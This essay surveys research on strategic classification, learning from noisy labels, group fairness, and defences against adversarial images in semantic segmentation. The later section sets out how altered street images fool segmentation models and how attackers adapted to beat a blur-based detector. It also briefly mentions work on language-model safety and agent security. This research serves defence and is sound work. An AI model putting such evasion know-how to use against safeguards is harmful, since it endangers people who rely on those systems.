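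Zhang and colleagues found examples of these effects with FICO credit scores. Anticipating manipulation reduced unfairness between Hispanic and Black borrowers but increased it between Black borrowers and another group. For white and Asian borrowers, a lender that ignored manipulation did better with a fairness constraint than without one. This can happen because such a lender starts from the wrong cutoff, and the constraint may move it in the right direction. However, the credit data don't record who manipulated a score, so the experiments can't test the cheating rule.

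### Paying people to improve

Chapter 5 of Jin's dissertation adds the option of real improvement. Jin also wrote a paper on this subject with Zhang, Khalili, Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu. In the model, people who can reach the cutoff do just enough to reach it, either by improving or by gaming, whichever raises their score more for the effort.

Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to someone who can reach the cutoff by gaming at a cost of 0.8 or by improving at a cost of 1.2. Gaming leaves a gain of 0.2 and improvement a loss of 0.2, so the person games. If the bank pays a third of the cost of improvement, both options cost 0.8. The person no longer has a preference and, in Jin's model, follows the mechanism's direction to improve. A slightly larger discount would make improvement strictly better. In general, the smallest discount that works is

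Δc = c_I − (r_I / r_G) · c_G

where c_I and c_G are the costs of a unit of improvement and of gaming, and r_I and r_G are the amounts by which they raise the score. Here r_I and r_G are equal, so the discount is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

The bank accepts this person with or without the discount, so it benefits only from the higher chance of repayment. If a correct decision is worth 1 to the bank, that chance has to rise by more than 40 percentage points for the discount to leave the bank better off. A rise from 30 to 75 per cent would leave it 0.05 better off, while a rise from 30 to 60 per cent would leave it 0.1 worse off.

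A selfish bank may therefore want to subsidise some applicants and not others. If the chance of repayment rises more steeply closer to the cutoff, the bank should favour people near it, since they need a smaller subsidy for each unit of benefit. Finding the best subsidy is computationally intractable in general, but for this case Jin gives a fast algorithm that finds a subsidy on which the bank doesn't lose money.

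Jin tested the mechanism on FICO data, assuming that improvement costs twice as much as gaming and that applicants can game their scores by up to a quarter of the full range. The bank did better with subsidies than without, as expected, since it can always choose not to offer any. Across different cutoffs, the bank's gain and the applicants' improvement were closely correlated (0.92), so their interests were largely aligned.

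The results were less encouraging when Jin compared white borrowers with Hispanic borrowers, whose scores were lower at the start. At low cutoffs the Hispanic group improved slightly more, but at high cutoffs the white group improved much more. The bank's subsidy didn't change who got a loan, so it had no effect on demographic parity.

To study a cost disadvantage, Jin split the white borrowers into two artificial groups with the same scores and made both actions 25 per cent more expensive for the smaller group. The bank's subsidy then widened the gaps in improvement and equal opportunity, because the larger group was cheaper to subsidise. Jin proves that the improvement gap always widens when groups differ only in costs and a bank chooses the subsidy that benefits it most.

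A government could run the scheme instead, taxing the bank for its more accurate decisions and using the money for subsidies. A government that aimed to maximize improvement produced the largest gaps between groups. One that aimed for fairness greatly reduced the gaps, sometimes to zero, and still achieved more improvement than the bank's own subsidy.

Jin requires that the government cover its costs and that both the bank and the applicants prefer to take part. These requirements conflicted in the security games, but here they can all be met whenever the bank could have run a profitable subsidy itself. This is probably because a bank that refuses the tax also loses the benefit of the subsidy, whereas a firm that left the security scheme kept most of its protection. Jin describes the requirements as common in mechanism design, so they may not have come from Mingyan Liu. But she had been working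 on the conflict between them for about a decade and chaired Jin's dissertation committee, so this is one of the more convincing links between her security research and the later work on decisions about people.

Whoever pays the subsidy has to distinguish improvement from gaming, which can be difficult in practice. A college can subsidise tutoring without paying for stand-ins, but a bank would find it harder to reward applicants for paying off debt without also rewarding some who had only moved it elsewhere.

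### Do people respond rationally?

Naghizadeh's later paper *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) also models both gaming and improvement. In it, fairness constraints can reduce the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve and increase the advantaged group's. This is probably because the constraint makes acceptance easier for the disadvantaged group, so fewer of its members need to improve. The effect is worse if the firm doesn't anticipate how people will respond. In the 2022 model, less manipulation looked like a benefit of a fairness rule, but it may come with less improvement.

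*Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) restates a result by Estornell and colleagues that, when people manipulate their features, a classifier trained to be fair can end up with a larger gap between groups than one trained without a fairness rule. Keeping the rule secret isn't a simple solution, because it can cause qualified people to be rejected.

These predictions depend on people working out their best response. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested whether people do this. They recruited 100 people online and asked them to advise a family member on how to spend ten hours preparing a college application. A bar graph showed how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application. Some participants saw two parts, a resume and a cover letter, and others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile.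 The weights were either similar or clearly unequal. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5, and each further hour added 1.

| Condition | Best answer | All hours on one part | Other suboptimal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
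| Four parts, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

With similar weights, 35 of 52 participants found a best answer, but with unequal weights only 6 of 48 did. Even the first result may overstate their ability, since one of the best answers was to divide the hours equally, which requires no calculation.

With two unequal parts, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the resume and two on the cover letter. On average, participants spent 2.13 hours too few on the resume. With four unequal parts, they spent 4.11 hours too few on the interview and 1.76 hours on the LinkedIn profile, when the best plan was to spend none there.

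Ebrahimi and colleagues explain most of this with a standard model from behavioural economics, in which people underestimate large weights and overestimate small ones. But a tendency to spread the hours evenly would produce much the same answers. In each of these three cases, the average answer was between 70 and 75 per cent of the way from the best plan to an equal split. The researchers also suggest that some participants may have wanted to put time into every part.

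The study was small and used a hypothetical task. Participants also didn't have to choose between cheating and improving, so it doesn't directly test the rule in the 2022 paper. But participants had accurate information about the weights and the effect of each hour, which real applicants rarely get. If most people make mistakes under those conditions, it seems unsafe to assume that they respond optimally to a bank.

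These mistakes can help or hurt the decision maker. People who misjudge a classifier are worse at gaming it, but a firm loses out if many of those who fall short are qualified. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the firm can lose out even when it knows about the bias and adjusts its rule. The mistakes can also undermine Jin's discount. Because it makes the two options exactly equal in cost, someone who slightly underestimates how much improvement would raise their score will still choose gaming.

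Other researchers are now working on the same problem. *Beyond Rational Illusion*, a 2026 conference paper, covers strategic classification with psychological biases. Xueru Zhang's group has a different reason to reconsider the standard model. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, they point out that people increasingly ask language models for advice before responding to a decision rule.

### Repeated decisions

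Jin has also worked on performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they are meant to predict. Such a model θ should have a low "performative risk", which *ProFL* (2024) defines as its average error on D(θ), the data that result from using it. Suppose a bank charges more when it expects more defaults, so that a predicted default rate of p per cent leads to an actual rate of 5 + 0.5p. Predicting 5 per cent leads to 7.5, predicting 7.5 leads to 8.75, and the predicted and actual rates eventually settle at 10. The prediction is then correct, but only because the bank's prices have doubled the default rate from 5 per cent.

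*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, cites Jin's paper on performative federated learning. In this setting, several parties train a model together, and its use changes each party's data differently. The topic combines Jin's interest in strategic behaviour with the distributed learning that Zhang and Mingyan Liu had studied earlier.

Mingyan Liu's own recent papers on strategic classification give the decision maker more options than a single yes or no. In *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), it can decline to decide. Unsurprisingly, using this option optimally never makes the decision maker worse off, since it moves first and can choose never to abstain. The option can also deter manipulation if manipulating is hard enough. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) combines abstention with a series of increasingly difficult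 tests, and looks for sequences in which people who never game the tests do better in the long run than people who never improve.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) has a more striking result, on people who can move up or down through several levels. It starts from a limit in Jin's earlier papers. If people face only one decision and a unit of improvement costs more than a unit of gaming, no choice of cutoff can persuade them to improve. With repeated decisions, part of an improvement lasts into the next round, so a person has less to do then. Let βγ be the share that lasts multiplied by the weight people give to the next round. The effective cost of improvement is then (1 − βγ)c⁺ instead of c⁺, and improvement is impossible to encourage only if

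(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

where c⁻ is the cost of gaming. With the earlier costs of 1.2 and 0.8, improvement becomes possible once βγ exceeds one third. If half of an improvement lasts and people value the next round at 90 per cent of the current one, βγ is 0.45 and the effective cost is 0.66, which is less than the cost of gaming. The prospect of future decisions can thus do the work of Jin's one-third discount without anyone paying a subsidy.

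The cutoffs still have to be right, and people have to plan several rounds ahead, which is a lot to expect given how participants did in Naghizadeh's study. The paper is evidence of influence in the other direction, because Mingyan Liu is building on a limit that she and Jin worked out while Jin was her student.

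## Yang Liu on wrong labels and Chaowei Xiao on altered inputs

Most of the models in the previous two sections assume that a bank's records correctly show which past applicants were qualified. Yang Liu has spent much of his career on what to do when such records are wrong. Chaowei Xiao works on a version of the problem in which someone has altered the input on purpose.

### Choosing workers without an answer key

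Companies often pay people online to label training data, for example by saying whether a photo contains a tree. Some workers are careful and others guess, but the company doesn't have the right answers to check their labels against. Yang Liu and Mingyan Liu treated the choice of workers as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in sequential decision theory. In this problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying new options against using the best one so far. The payoff is normally visible after each choice, but here it never is because nobody finds out whether the label was right.

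Using more workers isn't always better. Suppose three workers are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all three is right 79 per cent of the time, so the company would do better to rely on the first worker alone. With 20 workers there are more than a million possible teams. But the best team always consists of the most accurate workers, so the company only has to decide how many to include.

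To find out who is accurate, the algorithm gives some tasks to every worker several times. It takes the majority answer as the truth and scores workers by how often they agree with it. The remaining tasks go to the team with the highest estimated accuracy. If M workers have an average accuracy of p̄ and make mistakes independently, the chance that their majority is right is at least

1 − exp(−2M(p̄ − ½)²)

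If workers are right 70 per cent of the time on average, this formula guarantees that nine of them have a better than even chance of producing a correct majority. The formula is cautious, since five workers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority 84 per cent of the time.

Over T tasks, the total loss compared with always using the best team grows at most in proportion to (log T)². Going from a thousand tasks to a million multiplies the main term of this bound by only four. A weighted vote lowers the loss further. It gives a worker with accuracy p a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). In the example, the first worker's vote counts for 2.2 and the other two count for 0.4 each, so the first worker's vote always decides the answer.

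The method's weak point is its assumption that workers make mistakes independently. If most workers mistake a tall shrub for a tree, asking them again will produce the same wrong answer, and the one worker who gets it right will look unreliable. In the 2017 journal version, Yang Liu and Mingyan Liu added a filter for dishonest or very incompetent workers and let a worker's accuracy vary by type of task. Neither addition would help much if most of the crowd shared a misconception. *Finding One's Best Crowd* (Yang Liu and Mingyan Liu, 2016) also applied online learning to similar data sources, such as those in financial markets and network measurement.

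### Peer loss

When a company trains a model, it may have the workers' labels but no longer have access to the workers. Most earlier methods for learning from noisy labels needed to know the noise rates (how often each kind of label was wrong). Yang Liu and Guo (2019) proposed a method in *Peer Loss Functions* that usually doesn't need these rates.

A model learns by minimising a loss, ℓ, which is high when its prediction disagrees with the label. For each example n, peer loss subtracts a second loss, calculated by pairing the input from one random example with the label from another:

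ℓ_peer = ℓ(f(x_n), ỹ_n) − ℓ(f(x_n1), ỹ_n2)

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for input x, and ỹ is the recorded label, which may be wrong. Because the second pair is mismatched, a model can agree with it only by chance. Subtracting that pair's term removes the credit a model would get for matching the overall mix of labels without learning anything about individuals.

Suppose a bank has records on 1,000 past applicants, of whom 500 were qualified. The records wrongly list 300 of the qualified applicants as unqualified and 50 of the unqualified ones as qualified, so they list only 250 people as qualified.

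| Model | Disagreements with the records | Expected disagreements in 1,000 mismatched pairs | Total peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts exactly the qualified applicants | 350 | 500 | −150 |
| Rejects everyone | 250 | 250 | 0 |

Ordinary training would prefer the model that rejects everyone. Peer loss prefers the perfect one.

The general argument is short. Let e_1 be the share of qualified people recorded as unqualified, and e_0 the share of unqualified people recorded as qualified. The average loss on the recorded labels equals

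(1 − e_1 − e_0) × (average loss on the true labels) + B

where B is the average of e_1·ℓ(f(x), 0) + e_0·ℓ(f(x), 1). B depends on the model's predictions but not on whether they are right, and it can pull training towards the wrong model. The mismatched pairs contain labels with the same error rates, so their average loss includes the same B, and the subtraction removes it:

E_recorded[ℓ_peer] = (1 − e_1 − e_0) × E_true[ℓ_peer]

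As long as e_1 and e_0 add up to less than 1, the multiplier is positive and the same model minimises both sides, so nobody needs to know the multiplier's value. But more noise makes the multiplier smaller, which makes good and bad models harder to tell apart. In the example, the multiplier is 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, and by Yang Liu and Guo's bound, this requires about 11 times as many examples as clean labels would for the same guarantee.

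Peer loss also weights errors unequally when one class is more common. With equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people, minimising peer loss on the true labels is the same as minimising errors. If 90 per cent are qualified, an error on an unqualified person counts nine times as much as one on a qualified person. Weighting the subtracted term can correct this, but the right weight depends on the noise rates. Yang Liu and Guo either balanced the dataset or chose the weight by testing several on held-out data, which also had noisy labels.

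They tested the method on ten standard datasets after flipping some of the labels. The figures below are accuracies for three of the datasets without balancing, with 40 per cent of positive labels and 20 per cent of negative ones flipped. The correction method in the third column had an advantage because the researchers gave it the true noise rates.

| Dataset | Peer loss | Correction with known noise rates | Ordinary training |
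|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 91.2% | 84.0% | 72.5% |
| German | 67.6% | 68.1% | 53.5% |
| Image | 67.2% | 75.5% | 59.9% |

Peer loss beat ordinary training on all three, by a wide margin on Splice, but on Image another method that doesn't need the noise rates reached 86 per cent. Peer loss's main assumption is that every example within a class is equally likely to have a wrong label. The flipped labels met this assumption exactly, but real mistakes are more common in difficult cases.

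### Label errors that differ by group

Labels may also be wrong more often for some groups of people, which connects this work to fairness. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Yang Liu and Levy, 2020) gives the example of diseases that doctors diagnose less reliably in women.

Suppose groups A and B each have 500 qualified people. The records wrongly list 10 per cent of those in A and 30 per cent of those in B as unqualified, leaving 450 recorded as qualified in A and 350 in B. A model that reproduces the records accepts 100 per cent of the people recorded as qualified in each group, so it appears to satisfy equal opportunity perfectly. But it accepts only 90 per cent of the people who are actually qualified in A and 70 per cent in B.

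Wang and colleagues give a formula for this gap. If a model accepts people recorded as qualified at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for people recorded as unqualified, the true gap among qualified people is

(difference between those two acceptance rates) × (difference between the groups' error rates)

In the example this is 1 × 0.2, or 20 points. A model that accepts 80 per cent of people recorded as qualified and 30 per cent of those recorded as unqualified would have a gap of 10 points. So a model becomes more unfair as it fits the faulty records better.

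The formula assumes that the model treats everyone with the same recorded label alike, whatever their true qualification. This is true of a model that memorises its records. It may be roughly true if the features reflect the same bias as the labels, as when a prejudiced loan officer wrote both. But Wang and colleagues also assume that label errors don't depend on a person's features. In that case, a model that has learned a general pattern accepts qualified people with the wrong label as often as those with the right one. In the example, equal acceptance rates on the records would then mean that equal opportunity does hold.

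The broader warning doesn't depend on the formula. In another of the paper's examples, group A's labels are all correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A classifier that accepts half of the recorded positives in each group accepts half of the true positives in A but two thirds in B. The formula would give 42 per cent for B. Without the wrong labels, each group could have had a perfect classifier, so both are worse off.

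An experiment on the Adult income dataset had a similar result. The researchers flipped 30 per cent of the women's labels and left the men's unchanged. Requiring equal opportunity reduced the gap in true positive rates from 4.7 points to 1.8, but mostly by making the classifier give nearly everyone a positive prediction. The false positive rate for men rose from 47 to 84 per cent, and accuracy for men fell from 80 to 73 per cent even though their labels were correct.

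One proposed remedy is a version of peer loss weighted by group. Ordinary peer loss shrinks each group's loss by its own multiplier, 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B in the example, so mistakes about B count for less. Dividing each group's loss by its multiplier corrects this. But the developer then has to estimate how noisy each group's labels are, which gives up some of peer loss's original advantage.

### Yang Liu's debts to Michigan and Harvard

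Yang Liu has kept working on imperfect labels. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Yang Liu 0018*, lists 2025 papers on detecting anomalies in time series when the labels mark only rough segments and on using causal reasoning to reduce bias in large language models. A 2024 paper on measuring language models' false statements without verified answers, by weighting for expertise, is the closest in subject to the crowdsourcing work. He has also continued to publish with Mingyan Liu, including papers on long-term fairness and a 2024 paper on fair classifiers that can decline to decide.

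Yang Liu and Guo took the form of peer loss from peer prediction, a set of methods for paying people for honest answers by comparing them with other people's. They discuss several peer prediction papers, including one from 2017 by Yang Liu and Yiling Chen, but not the 2015 paper with Mingyan Liu. Yang Liu also thanks Chen for "inspiring early discussions" of the problem. Peer loss and the 2015 method both use noisy answers in place of a truth that nobody can check, and both work only if those answers are better than chance, but these similarities don't show that one led directly to the other.

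Yang Liu was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard from 2016 to 2018, hosted by Chen, according to an IEEE biography. The biography also says he arrived at Santa Cruz in 2019, which is probably why the Santa Cruz page gives that year for his doctorate. In *Learning to Incentivize*, from his time at Harvard, he and Chen studied how much to pay workers for matching each other's answers when the work takes more effort for some than for others. The method behind peer loss therefore seems to come mainly from Harvard. Mingyan Liu has a stronger claim to the underlying question of how to learn from people whose answers nobody can verify, since he was working on it with her before he left Michigan.

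Yang Liu also worked on cybersecurity at Michigan. The IEEE biography says that FICO later acquired his research on forecasting security incidents, presumably through QuadMetrics. In 2018 he and Xiao coauthored a paper with Mingyan Liu and Bo Li on spotting software vulnerabilities that attackers had begun to exploit.

### Detecting altered images

Xiao's best-known early papers, however, are about adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. Xiao lists two from 2018, written with Mingyan Liu, Li, Dawn Song and others, on how such inputs can mislead image classifiers. In a third paper, *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) worked on defence, looking for a way to recognise altered images of street scenes.

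In semantic segmentation, a model labels every pixel of an image, for instance as road, car or pedestrian. A self-driving car could use these labels to detect what is in front of it. An attacker might alter the image too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the labels show an empty road. In the tests, some altered images caused the model to produce labels that formed the outline of Hello Kitty instead of a street.

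The defence relies on the fact that the model uses the surrounding pixels to label each one. In a normal photo, a car still looks like a car if the edge of the picture moves a little. The alteration in an adversarial example tends to lose its effect when the model sees only part of the image. The check works as follows:

1. Pick two random square patches of 512 by 512 pixels, one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction from the other.
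2. Run the model on each patch separately.
3. Compare the two sets of labels in the area where the patches overlap.
4. Repeat this for K pairs and average the results.
5. Flag the image if the average is lower than a threshold set from normal images.

The patches share between 77 and 88 per cent of their area, so the model labels most of the pixels twice. To measure agreement for each class, such as "car", the researchers divide the number of pixels that get this label both times by the number that get it at least once. They then average over the classes. Suppose the overlap has 100 pixels, and the first run labels 60 of them road and 40 car. If the second run changes ten pixels from road to car, the score is the average of 50/60 and 40/50, or 0.82. If it changes 40 from road to car and 20 from car to road, the score is 0.25.

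Xiao and colleagues tested the check on two segmentation models, using 500 altered images for each dataset. They report results as AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The check scored between 92 and 97 per cent against one of the two attack methods they used when it had a single pair of patches, and 100 per cent when it had five pairs.

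Those results are for an attacker who doesn't know about the check. A simpler detector, which blurs the image and looks for changes in the labels, did about as well against such an attacker. When the attacker designed the image to survive blurring, the simpler detector's AUC fell to 0 per cent in several tests. That is much worse than guessing, because blurring now changed the labels less in the altered images than in the normal ones.

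The patch check held up much better. Detection stayed near 100 per cent even when Xiao and colleagues let the attacker optimise for K random patches as well as the whole image. They suggest that the number of possible patches protects the defender. A photo of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 788,000 positions for a patch of this size, and the attacker can't know which ones the defender will pick. They also found that an image altered to fool one model rarely fooled another, even if the two differed only in their random starting values. This would make an attack harder for someone without access to the model.

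This is strong evidence that the check works against the attacks the researchers tried, but it doesn't prove that no attack can succeed. The paper cites work by Carlini and Wagner that broke ten earlier detection methods. The check is also slow. With 50 pairs, the model has to run 100 more times for each image, which would be hard to do in a moving car. Five pairs were enough in the basic tests, though.

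Asking a model the same question repeatedly and looking for inconsistent answers resembles what Yang Liu and Mingyan Liu did with workers. Xiao and colleagues don't cite that work, so the resemblance may well be a coincidence.

### From detection to purification

A detector can flag an altered image, but the car still has to identify what is on the road. By 2022 Xiao was working on purification, which tries to remove the alteration from an input before it reaches the classifier. The method uses a diffusion model, a program trained to remove noise from images and best known for generating new ones. The defender first adds enough random noise to the input to mask a small alteration, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. Ideally, this removes the alteration too and keeps the real content. Too little noise leaves some of the alteration in place, while too much destroys details that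 the classifier needs.

Purification puts every image through the same process, so unlike the patch check, it doesn't require deciding whether an image is suspicious. The noise it adds is also random, so an attacker can't predict it exactly.

Mingyan Liu coauthored one of Xiao's purification papers about two years after she chaired his dissertation committee. Kun Jin and Xiao were two of its four equal first contributors, and Li and Song were also coauthors. Weili Nie led another paper in this line of work with Xiao and Anima Anandkumar, but without any of the Michigan or Berkeley researchers. Nie and Anandkumar worked on both papers, so they could have brought the method to the group.

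Xiao's more recent projects, including SafeVision, PRISM and ARMOR, concern the safety of language models and of models that handle both images and text. This problem differs from that of an altered street photo, where the defender wants to recover the correct labels. A model may understand the words of a harmful request disguised as an innocent one and still need to refuse it. Xiao's website also mentions a newer interest in the security of robots and of AI agents that operate computers.

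### Shared credit for Xiao's work

Mingyan Liu probably had less influence on the subject of Xiao's early papers than her position as committee chair suggests. Song had coauthored work on adversarial examples by 2016, and Li by 2017. In 2017 Xiao also worked with Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, but not Mingyan Liu, on making classifiers harder to evade. Every adversarial example paper of hers that the 2018 defence paper cites was written with Xiao, Li and Song. She may have entered the field through her student and his collaborators.

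Mingyan Liu's long experience in security could still have shaped how Xiao approached these problems. Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it has the structure of a Stackelberg game, with the defender moving first. But such testing is a long-standing principle in security, and Xiao and colleagues credit the suggestion to Carlini and Wagner. The 2018 paper on software vulnerabilities is much closer to her own research.

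Xiao's later collaborations support the same conclusion. Li coauthored several of the language model papers on Xiao's website and Vorobeychik coauthored at least one, but Mingyan Liu coauthored none of them.
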